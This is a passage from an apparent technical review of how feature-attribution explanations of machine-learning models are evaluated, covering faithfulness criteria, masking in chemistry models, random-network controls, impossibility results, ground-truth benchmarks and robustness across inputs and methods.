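Feature 1 ranks first on sufficiency because it nearly produces the prediction by itself, although the other two features can largely compensate when it is removed. Feature 2 ranks first on comprehensiveness because the prediction drops sharply without it, even though it has little effect alone.

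This model is a little odd, since adding feature 3 to feature 1 lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.2. The reversal does not depend on that. Shanklin and colleagues built a score for four features that never falls when a feature is added, and that reaches 20 when all four are present. They then wrote down three attributions, each of which wins on a different criterion:

| Scores for the four features | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
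|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attribution with zero infidelity ranks last on both other criteria. Reporting only one of these numbers therefore partly determines which explanation will look best.

### How to choose a criterion

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness criteria differ because they measure different quantities, so better measurement would not bring them together. They rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that each involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but a list of features can be read in more than one way. It could mean that the prediction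 depends on these features, or that these features are enough to produce it.

Shanklin and colleagues propose first settling what the explanation claims in its particular use, then justifying each of the three choices by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed picking the reasons with Shapley values that compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The bank's researchers allowed for such a reference but used a strong applicant in their own illustration.

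The setting does not determine how to treat interactions between features. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. If that entry was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case, but it would fail when two faults are present and either is enough to trigger the same penalty, because correcting only one would leave the score unchanged.

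The approach narrows the choice but does not always settle it, and a researcher could misuse it by looking at the results first and then finding a justification. It does suit laboratory work well. A geneticist who plans to silence a gene wants to know what happens to the prediction without it, which is close to comprehensiveness. A bioengineer looking for the shortest piece of DNA that still switches a gene on needs sufficiency. If either of two genes is enough to produce an effect, each has perfect sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of zero, so it makes sense to report both measures.

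### Deleting a feature without breaking the input

All of these criteria require the tester to remove features, but most data have no neutral way to do this. If a temperature is set to zero, for example, the model receives a freezing temperature rather than a missing one. The problem is worse in chemistry, where a common way to remove an atom is to set all the numbers that describe it to zero but leave its bonds in place. This produces a molecule that could not exist.

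*Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which blanking out atoms spoils a test. First, the model was not trained on such molecules, so a change in its prediction may only reflect how unfamiliar the input is. Second, the model can still detect the size and shape of the part that was meant to be hidden. This is because the models are graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points and bonds as links and pass messages along the links, and these messages still travel through blanked atoms.

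Their alternative, counterfactual masking, replaces the fragment instead of blanking it. An attribution method identifies the important atoms, the tester removes them, and a generator fills the gap with a different fragment that fits, repeating this to make several new molecules. The tester then compares the original prediction with the average prediction for the new molecules. Janisiów and colleagues tried two generators. CReM takes fragments from a chemical database, using only those already found in the same surroundings, while DiffLinker is a neural network that builds a new fragment in three-dimensional space.

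To measure the leak, they collected pairs of molecules that share a common core and picked pairs for which a model predicted very different solubility. They then masked everything outside the core. A perfect mask would make the two predictions identical. Janisiów and colleagues report the average difference that remained, separately for parts attached to the core at one point and at several:

| Masking | Remaining difference, one attachment point | Pairs handled | Remaining difference, several attachment points | Pairs handled |
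|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.81 | 517 | 2.52 | 638 |
| Setting features to zero | 2.08 | 517 | 1.60 | 638 |
| Replacement with CReM | 1.68 | 454 | 1.32 | 341 |
| Replacement with DiffLinker | 1.81 | 347 | 1.59 | 386 |

Zeroing left about three quarters of the original difference in place for parts with one attachment point. Replacement did better but was still far from perfect. The comparison is also uneven, because CReM found valid replacements for only 341 of the 638 pairs with several attachment points, so its average covers a different and perhaps easier set of molecules.

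The choice of mask also changes which attribution method looks most faithful. Janisiów and colleagues trained 18 models on each of five chemical datasets. They then masked the 10% of atoms that a method scored as raising or lowering the prediction most, and counted how often the prediction moved in the expected direction. With random scores, it does so about 50% of the time. The table compares Integrated Gradients with Grad-CAM, a method that combines the activity and the gradients in a late layer of the network.

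| Property predicted | Grad-CAM, zeroing | Integrated Gradients, zeroing | Grad-CAM, CReM | Integrated Gradients, CReM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks liver enzyme CYP2D6 | 84% | 76% | 71% | 52% |
| Blocks liver enzyme CYP3A4 | 79% | 84% | 72% | 56% |
| Lipophilicity | 84% | 81% | 76% | 61% |
| Solubility | 76% | 77% | 63% | 68% |
| Blocks heart channel hERG | 79% | 70% | 72% | 54% |

For CYP3A4, Integrated Gradients comes out ahead when atoms are set to zero but well behind when they are replaced. Janisiów and colleagues suspect that leaks inflate the scores under zeroing. Another possible reason is that researchers often run Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, so the method and the zeroing test both measure the effect of atoms relative to zero. Replacement uses a different baseline because it compares the atoms with realistic alternatives.

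These percentages are also less reliable than they look. They vary by 10 to 23 points (one standard deviation) across models and data splits. Before scoring, the team discarded any new molecule if the attribution method rated its replacement atoms as more influential than the originals, so the choice of test cases depended partly on the method being tested. With DiffLinker, no method averaged above 59% on any dataset.

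In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed instead to avoid unnatural inputs by deleting the features from the training data and retraining the model. The new model has then been trained on inputs that lack those features. But it may have learned to rely on something else, so the result is weak evidence about the original model, which the scientist wanted to explain.

### Random networks and the dead salmon

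In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need the same kind of control. The natural control is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some saliency maps still look plausible when the weights are randomised. A map that stays much the same after randomisation cannot describe what the network learned.

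The paper turns this into a statistical test with a null hypothesis, namely that random computation would have produced an equally good explanation. The tester chooses a statistic $T$ that measures how good the explanation is, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose the trained network scores 0.6 and one of 20 random networks scores at least as high. Then $\hat{p} = 2/21$, or about 0.10, and the explanation does not pass the usual threshold of 0.05. With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, so even this small number can be enough for an explanation to pass.

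The paper's experiments concern probes, not attributions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some piece of information from a network's internal activity. For the language model BERT, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still preserves much of the information in the words themselves, so beating chance is weak evidence of what the model has learned. For recognising parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

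For attributions, the paper suggests that $T$ could be the correlation between the scores and the real effects of changing the inputs. This choice can penalize a good attribution method, because a random network is still a function and a good method will describe it accurately. In a linear model with random weights, for example, input times gradient exactly matches the effect of zeroing each input. A perfect method would therefore do as well on the random networks as on the trained one, and the test would give it a large p-value.

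The random-network test is better suited to claims about learning. A geneticist might claim that a model's high scores fall on known protein binding sites because the model has learned to recognise them. If the high scores of random networks with the same architecture fall on those sites just as often, the claim fails. Testers can use other null hypotheses for other claims, for instance by shuffling the training labels, or by randomising a single block of the network to see whether that block matters.

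### An impossibility theorem

A third line of work asks what anyone can infer from an attribution, even a correctly computed one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied attributions with two properties that Integrated Gradients and SHAP both have:

- **Completeness.** As before, the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline's prediction. If the baseline is a distribution $\mu$, such as the whole training set, its average prediction counts: $\sum_j a_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$.
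- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable's score is what it would be if its own function were the whole model.

A user who sees only the attribution wants to know how the prediction changes when one variable moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value, for example whether the prediction rises or falls, or whether it responds at all. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a choice between two hypotheses. They measure the user's success by specificity (how often the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true) and sensitivity (how often the user rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true), each in the worst case among all models that fit the hypothesis. Ignoring the attribution and rejecting the first hypothesis at random with probability $p$ gives a specificity of $1 - p$ and a sensitivity of $p$, which add up to 1.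 Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total.

A drug with one input, the dose, shows why. Compare two possible models of the response:

$$g(x) = x, \qquad h(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & x \leq \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 3 - 2x & x > \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

Both $g$ and $h$ give 0 at a dose of zero and 1 at a dose of one. With a baseline of zero, completeness therefore forces the attribution at a dose of one to be 1 under both. But raising the dose slightly above one increases the response under $g$ and decreases it under $h$, which peaks at a dose of one half. A doctor who sees only the score cannot tell which model is in use. Linearity extends the problem to models with many variables. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function, and that function can take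 any shape between the baseline and the patient's value without changing the score.

The theorem's main conditions are that the variable can move continuously around its present value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the small interval the user asks about. The class of models must also be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions with the local behaviour in question. Neural networks of reasonable size with the common ReLU activation (which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged) meet this last condition.

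Researchers have made the inference that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. A score of zero does not in general justify that conclusion, because a model's output can rise and fall between the baseline and the input and end where it started.

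The result does not, however, cover linear models, for which most methods give the right answer, or the gradient, which is not complete. The gradient reliably describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change, while complete and linear methods can fail even at that. The result also concerns the worst case, so a user who knows more about the model, for instance that the response never falls as the dose rises, may be able to do better. Bilodeau and colleagues partly close this gap by proving that the methods also often fail on average for simple polynomial models, and with experiments on eight datasets. They expect the proof to carry over to discrete inputs that take more than a few values, which excludes the yes-or-no inputs that encode DNA letters. The drug's score of 1 is still exactly right about the difference between no dose and a full dose, and is misleading only if it is taken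 to describe the effect of a small change in dose.

They advise deciding on the question first and then running the model many times on inputs relevant to it. For the drug, that means computing the prediction at a slightly higher dose. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, in which ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features instead of each feature separately.

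### Early benchmarks with a planted rule

A ground-truth benchmark avoids the disagreement between criteria by fixing the right answer in advance. Its designers invent a rule, generate data from it, train a model on the data, and check whether the attributions recover the rule. Genomics has a benchmark of this kind that uses planted variants, and climate science and chemistry had their own benchmarks by 2023.

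Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points and the same correlations between places as real observations. The quantity to predict was an additively separable function, which is a sum of separate curves, one for each grid point:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \cdots + C_{458}(x_{458}), \qquad C_i(0) = 0$$

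Each curve consists of straight pieces with different slopes, so a warm anomaly can have a different effect from a cold one. Because the grid points do not interact, the correct attribution for grid point $i$ against a baseline of zeros is $C_i(x_i)$. For example, if $F = |x_1| + 2x_2$ and the input is (−1, ½), each variable contributes 1. The gradient is (−1, 2), which has the wrong sign for the first variable.

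The network explained over 99% of the variance in new data, compared with 65% for a linear regression. Across 100,000 test maps, the gradient had almost no correlation with the correct attribution. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, the basic LRP rule and occlusion (setting one grid point to zero and recording the change) all had average correlations of about 0.8. The LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions mixed up the signs of the contributions. In one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the prediction when the Atlantic was lowering it.

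Occlusion and Integrated Gradients would both recover $C_i(x_i)$ exactly if applied to $F$ itself, giving a correlation of 1. The drop to 0.8 must therefore come almost entirely from the network, which predicts like $F$ but does not compute quite the same thing. Values at neighbouring grid points rise and fall together, so the network can probably shift weight from one point to another with little loss of accuracy. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the network only approximates $F$, and they used a million maps to make the approximation as close as possible.

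In a companion study of image networks, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) drew 500,000 pictures of circular and square frames and trained a network to decide which shape covered more pixels. Every pixel in a circle should count towards "circle" and every pixel in a square against it. The network was right on slightly over 99% of new pictures, though again this does not prove that it counted pixels in the intended way. The study found several weaknesses in common attribution methods. For example, some could not separate positive from negative contributions, and some ignored any pixel with a value of zero.

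The chemical benchmark uses the existing Crippen model, which estimates logP, a measure of how much more readily a compound dissolves in an oily solvent than in water. The model adds up a fixed contribution for each atom, determined only by which of about 100 types the atom belongs to. Rasmussen, Christensen and Jensen (2023), in *Do machines dream of atoms?*, trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the Crippen values of 150,000 molecules. They then computed atom scores for 5,000 other molecules and compared them with the true contributions, using an overlap measure that ranges from −1 to 1. The average overlap was 0.54, against 0.32 for a null attribution that gives every atom in a molecule the same score.

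Part of the shortfall arose because the model receives a list of the fragments present in a molecule, not a list of its atoms. To score one atom, the method removes every fragment that contains it, which can take away a large piece of the molecule. When Rasmussen and colleagues adjusted the true contributions to match this procedure, the average overlap rose to 0.75, but the null attribution also rose, to 0.61. In both versions the method scores only about a third of the way from the null to a perfect score, so the adjustment raises the overlap much more than it strengthens the evidence for the method. A graph neural network, with a method that removes one atom at a time, reached 0.47 against the unadjusted contributions.

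One molecule in this study shows what can go wrong when a planted rule is used as the benchmark. The model predicted a logP of 1.06, against a correct value of 1.07, but the overlap was −0.33 even after the adjustment. Rasmussen and colleagues traced the problem to a fragment from a ring of carbon and oxygen. The fragment raised the prediction by 0.36 when only two other fragments were present, but lowered it by 0.35 in the full molecule. The model had therefore learned an interaction that the Crippen rule does not contain, and the atom scores accurately reflected what the model did even though they looked wrong by the benchmark.

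### WOMBAT: networks with known logic

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that attributions can disagree with the planted rule either because the method failed or because the network learned something else. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) removes the second possibility by setting the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand instead of training them. Each network works like a logic circuit. Every layer checks whether an atom of the right kind has a neighbour of the right kind, and the network outputs a positive value only if the molecule contains a particular motif.

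The motifs come from a published list of 4,860 chemically meaningful patterns. Matuszek and colleagues tested every network on millions of real molecules from the PubChem database, including molecules that lack the motif but share much of its structure, and found no errors. They then ran seven attribution methods on up to 10,000 molecules with each motif and 10,000 without it, or at most 100 of each for the slowest methods. Their main measure was the probability that an atom in the motif ranks above an atom outside it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

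GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two methods designed for graph networks, did no better than chance on most motifs. Gradient-based methods and sampled Shapley values did much better, but their success depended on the network's final layer. In one version, the network takes the largest value in the molecule. In the other, the output for any real molecule is exactly 0 or 1. The gradient and input times gradient worked well with the first version but failed with the second, because the gradient is zero where the output is flat. Integrated Gradients improved with the second version and was often perfect, although it still failed on about 15% of molecules for one motif.

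When a network's weights are known, researchers can find out why an attribution method failed. In two molecules, Integrated Gradients ranked a carbon outside the motif above some of the atoms inside it, although the carbon has no effect on the prediction for the real molecule. Integrated Gradients computes its scores along a path from an all-zero input to the real molecule, passing through molecules whose atoms are only partly present. Near the point on this path where the output switches from 0 to 1, the carbon briefly helps to raise the output. Matuszek and colleagues used this finding to build a second network, with redundant messages between neighbouring atoms, for another motif. It gives the same answers as the original network on real molecules, but Integrated Gradients spreads its scores well beyond the motif.

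WOMBAT achieves this certainty by using less realistic networks. They detect only motifs without rings, which excludes the aromatic rings found in many drugs. Their outputs are binary, while chemists often want to predict a quantity such as solubility. Most importantly, they were not trained, and a trained network may spread its computation over many weights in ways that these circuits do not. Matuszek and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can be used to prove that a failure is possible and explain its cause, but not to determine how common it is in ordinary networks. They warn against using it to rank attribution methods.

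Even complete knowledge of what a network computes does not always determine the right attribution. If a molecule contains the motif twice, either copy would be enough for a positive answer. WOMBAT's designers chose to count the atoms of both copies as correct, but each copy on its own would score zero on comprehensiveness, since the network gives the same answer without it.

### Matched molecular pairs

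Researchers can test ordinary trained models on real molecules, without a planted rule, by using matched molecular pairs, in which the two molecules are identical except in one place. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, Harren and colleagues showed that combining measured binding strengths for such pairs with expert knowledge can be a powerful test of attributions, but is hard to quantify. The WISP benchmark is built on such pairs.

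A pair test compares the scores for two molecules that differ at one position. Suppose a model predicts 2.0 for one molecule and 2.7 for a partner that has a chlorine atom in place of a hydrogen. If the scores at that position also differ by about 0.7, they account for the model's response to the swap. If they differ by only 0.1, the attribution may have missed the effect, or the swap may have changed the contributions of the atoms that the two molecules share. A tester can tell these cases apart by checking whether the scores of the shared atoms also changed. Because both molecules are real, the test avoids the blanked atoms that cause problems for deletion tests.

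A test of faithfulness should compare the scores with the difference the model predicts between the two molecules, not the measured difference. If the model predicts a difference of 0.7 but the laboratory measures 0.2, an attribution that shows 0.7 still describes the model correctly, even though the model's prediction is wrong.

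## Robustness to changes in the input, the representation and the method

Two measurements of the same sample rarely give exactly the same numbers. If a model makes the same prediction for both but the attributions differ sharply, a scientist cannot tell which variables to follow up. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring input robustness as the largest change in attribution per unit of change in the input, within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the input $x$:

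$$L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|a(x') - a(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of scores for $x$, and the double bars stand for ordinary distance. A small $L(x)$ means that no nearby input has a very different attribution. No value of $L$ counts as good in general, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used $L$ only to compare methods. They had to search for the maximum, and an incomplete search can only underestimate it. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an almost indistinguishable copy. The network's probability for the breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map changed completely.

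### Two nearly identical inputs

A very simple function can behave the same way. Suppose a model outputs the higher of two thermometer readings, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and the baseline is zero for both.

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | 1, 0 | 1.00, 0 | 0.505, 0.495 |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1.00 | 0, 1 | 0, 1.00 | 0.495, 0.505 |

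On the straight path from (0,0) to the first input, $x_1$ is always slightly larger than $x_2$, so the slope with respect to $x_2$ is zero and Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit. For the second input, it gives all the credit to $x_2$. Shapley values hardly change between the two inputs. For the first input, $x_1$ adds 1.00 if it is added first and 0.01 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.505.

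The two inputs are about 0.014 apart, but their Integrated Gradients scores differ by 1.41, which is 100 times the distance between the inputs. If the readings differed by 0.001 instead of 0.01, this ratio would be 1,000, and it has no upper limit. For Shapley values, the ratio is 1 here and never exceeds about 1.15 for this function.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved that Shapley values can't jump between nearby inputs for a wide class of models, those whose output never changes faster than a certain rate. In these models, predictions made with some variables removed can't jump either, and Shapley values are calculated from those predictions. Gradients and Integrated Gradients depend on the slopes of the output, which can jump even where the output does not.

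The guarantee is weaker for conditional Shapley values. Their limit also depends on how quickly the distribution of the missing variables changes with the known ones, which can be very fast when one variable is almost a linear combination of the others. Genes whose expression levels rise and fall together come close to this case. Conditional Shapley values better suit questions about nature, but their guarantee is weaker on the data where biologists would like to use them.

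Approximation can also remove the advantage in practice. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that methods which alter the input and observe the output were generally less stable than gradient-based ones. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for randomly altered copies of the input, was often the least stable.

### When the scores ought to change

One objection to all such tests is that a faithful attribution should change if the model's computation changes. In the thermometer example, the output comes from the first reading in one case and the second in the other, and Integrated Gradients correctly shows this. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) makes this argument against studies that search for inputs with the same predicted label but different attributions. Neural networks are highly sensitive to small, well-chosen changes, so researchers can be expected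 to find such inputs. The model may reach the same label through different computations, in which case the difference in attributions is not evidence against the attribution method.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right standard depends on the purpose. A developer looking for a bug wants to see every influence on the output, including noise in the background of a picture. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon needs the influences that stay the same across neighbouring inputs, and may need an explanation that is more stable than the model. This is sensible, but such an explanation leaves out some of what the model does.

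### Keeping only unchanged predictions

One reply to the objection is to discard the cases in which the prediction changed. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, altered about 70,000 images by rotating them 15°, shifting them 20 pixels, brightening them, adding noise or compressing them heavily. They compared attributions only if the network still predicted the same class, and they reported three measures of similarity: whether the two maps have the same local patterns, whether they rank the inputs in the same order, and how far their 100 highest-scoring inputs overlap. These are the averages for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs:

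| Method | Local patterns (1 = identical) | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines. The published rank correlations run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no correlation, and the table converts them to the usual scale from −1 to 1. On that scale, the published figure of 0.60 for Integrated Gradients becomes only 0.21. Separate measures are useful here because the Integrated Gradients maps keep much of their local pattern but share only about 11 of their top 100 inputs.

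Grad-CAM's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the test favors blurry maps. In most of these networks, its map is a 7 by 7 grid stretched over the whole picture, which tends to hide small changes. The test also rotates the picture and then compares the maps pixel by pixel without rotating them back. If a dog's ear is important, its score should move with the ear when the picture is rotated. The test penalizes maps for this correct movement, and it penalizes detailed maps more than blurry ones.

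On average, the filter kept 35% of the pairs with added noise and 31% of the rotated pairs, but 1% or less for each of the other three changes. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that geometric changes disturb attributions more than changes in light or noise, but acknowledge that this is mostly a comparison of rotation with noise. They also report that the filter kept an average of 63% of pairs for ImageNet, which conflicts with their other figures, because the highest rates they report for each of the five changes average only 41%.

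The filter does not remove the objection either. Both thermometer inputs would pass the filter, because the output is exactly the same. In an image classifier, the predicted class can also stay the same while the network's confidence in it falls sharply.

### Redefining which inputs are similar

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, deal with part of this problem by requiring similar inputs to have similar outputs. Let $F_y$ be the logit, the raw score that the model gives the predicted class before converting it to a probability. An input $x'$ counts as similar to $x$ only if

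$$\|x' - x\| \le \rho \quad \text{and} \quad |F_y(x') - F_y(x)| \le \delta$$

The robustness measure OSR is the average distance between the attribution of $x$ and the attributions of similar inputs, so lower is better. A small image generator, trained separately for each picture, produces these inputs as variations with similar logits. Adding random noise works less well. In one example, the network misclassified about half of the copies with noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06.

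Kiourti and colleagues tested their measure, OSR, on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays, with one accurate and one inaccurate model for each. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both models in each pair. The rankings from an older measure, sensitivity, changed with the model. Integrated Gradients came last for a photograph classifier with 84% accuracy but fourth for one with 57%. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that OSR measures the attribution method and not the quality of the model.

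That conclusion may be right, but the ranking could also stay constant because OSR is a raw distance. Halving all of a method's scores would halve its OSR, so a method that generally produces small numbers will tend to look robust with any model. The limit on the output was also loose in practice. The published examples allow the logit to differ by 5, which can change the odds of the predicted class about 150-fold.

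The researchers' most useful finding is that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Its scores predicted least accurately how much the output changed when they removed sets of pixels. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient had high fidelity but low robustness. A method that gave every picture the same scores would be perfectly robust but useless, so a robustness score means little without a fidelity score.

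### Changes that should not matter in science

The two thermometer inputs also count as similar under this definition, because they are close together and have the same output. Whether their attributions should differ depends on how accurate the thermometers are, which is a fact outside the model. If each reading has a random error of 0.05 (one standard deviation), chance largely determines which one is higher. Averaging Integrated Gradients over simulated readings centred on 1.00 and 0.99 gives the first thermometer about 56% of the credit and the second 44%. This average describes the model's behaviour across readings the thermometers might have produced, which is more useful to a scientist than an all-or-nothing score that the next reading could reverse.

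A change of units should not change the attribution either. Suppose a model predicts $2T$ for a temperature of $T$ degrees Celsius. At 10 °C it predicts 20, and input times gradient also gives 20. Rewritten for kelvins, the model is $2(T - 273.15)$. It still predicts 20, but input times gradient now gives 283.15 × 2 = 566.3, because the zero point has moved. The gradient is 2 in both Celsius and kelvins, but 1.11 in Fahrenheit. Integrated Gradients gives 20 in all three units if the baseline stays at the same physical temperature, here 0 °C. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cite a 2017 study in which Kindermans and colleagues found that simple transformations of the input altered the results of most saliency methods.

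Choices about categories are harder to judge. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that the average SHAP score for the variable "race" fell whenever researchers kept one of its values and merged all the others before training a classifier, and that credit shifted to other variables. Some of this change is legitimate, since each grouping discards information and requires a new model. But an auditor who saw only one version could easily underestimate how much the predictions depend on race.

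### One molecule, several strings

Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string. Ethanol can be CCO or OCC, depending on which end of the molecule comes first, and larger molecules have many possible strings. An attribution that describes the molecule should give each atom the same score whichever string the model receives.

Hartog, Krüger and colleagues (2024), in *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI*, tested whether attribution scores change when the same molecule is written as a different text string. They used neural networks trained to predict from such strings whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria (the Ames test), and compared each atom's scores across strings for eight explanation methods. The scores differed considerably between strings, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP were among the methods that varied most. Scores from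 a model with random weights varied about as much as those from trained models. Hartog and colleagues suspect that the scores mostly reflect how the model splits the string into symbols, rather than what it has learned about toxicity.

Structural alerts are fragments that toxicologists already associate with mutations. Integrated Gradients and SHAP gave these fragments about 20% of the total attribution, but the share was similar in the random model, so it is not evidence that the trained models had learned any toxicology. Averaging the scores over several strings made the methods agree more with each other but did not increase the alerts' share.

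A network that reads text may well process CCO and OCC, two SMILES strings for ethanol, differently. If it does, the different attribution scores are correct and the problem is in the model rather than the attribution method. A developer needs to know which of the two is at fault to decide what to fix. The distinction matters less to a chemist, because either way the scores for a single string don't reliably describe the molecule.

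### Disagreement between methods

Scores for the same model and input can also change with the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, trained networks to predict how strongly drugs bind to two families of proteins, kinases and G-protein-coupled receptors. They scored the drugs' atoms with input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals. For each drug-protein pair, they took the highest-scoring half of the atoms under each method. Of the atoms that at least one method chose,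 all four chose an average of 15% for kinases and 16% for the receptors.

To judge this number, we need to know what chance would produce. If each method picked half the atoms at random, all four would choose a given atom with probability 1/16, and at least one would choose it with probability 15/16. The expected overlap is therefore about

$$\frac{1/16}{15/16} = \frac{1}{15} \approx 0.07$$

The four methods agree a little more than twice as much as chance. A reader who assumed that the figure was an average over pairs of methods would reach the wrong conclusion, because two random halves have an overlap of about 1/3, and 0.16 would then be worse than chance. The same calculation works for smaller selections:

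| Atoms selected by each method | Overlap, kinases | Overlap, receptors | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.0003 |
| Top 30% | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.011 |
| Top 50% | 0.153 | 0.164 | 0.067 |

The methods are clearly related, since the overlap for the top 10% is almost 50 times the chance level. But a chemist who looked only at that top 10% would seldom find an atom that all four methods had chosen. A single bad method is unlikely to be the cause of the low overlap. If three methods agreed perfectly and the fourth picked at random, the overlap for the top half would be 1/3. The actual result is close to 1/7, or 0.14, which is the overlap expected if two methods agreed perfectly and the other two picked at random.

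Mahindran and colleagues suggest that the atoms all four methods agree on are especially meaningful. In the kinase data, these consensus atoms made up 76% of the drug atoms within 2 ångströms of the protein's binding pocket, but few atoms are likely to lie that close. Within 4 ångströms, the usual limit for direct contact, the share was only 13%. An overlap of 0.15 implies that consensus atoms make up at most about 15% of a typical drug, so the 13% share is little evidence that they are concentrated at the contact surface.

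### Inaccurate models

Mahindran and colleagues blame the disagreement mainly on their models, which they say are not yet accurate enough to have learned one clear way of making a prediction. Khasanova and Tetko (2026) tested this idea in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction* by training a network to detect functional groups, such as the hydroxyl group in alcohols, which it did perfectly. They then compared attributions by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of scores are proportional. Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT were nearly identical, with distances below 0.004. Occlusion was about 0.03 from them, while Grad-CAM was much further away, at 0.21 to 0.36. Khasanova and Tetko had rescaled all the scores to lie between 0 and 1, which makes even unrelated lists look fairly similar. Two lists of random numbers spread evenly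 over that range have a distance of about 0.25, so Grad-CAM may have had little in common with the other methods.

Next, they trained the network on the Ames test and flipped up to half of the training labels to make it less accurate. Agreement weakened as accuracy fell, and it dropped sharply at a ROC-AUC of around 0.65. (ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The decline came from pairs that included Grad-CAM or occlusion. The three closely related methods kept agreeing with one another even when half the labels were wrong, so their agreement doesn't guarantee a good model.

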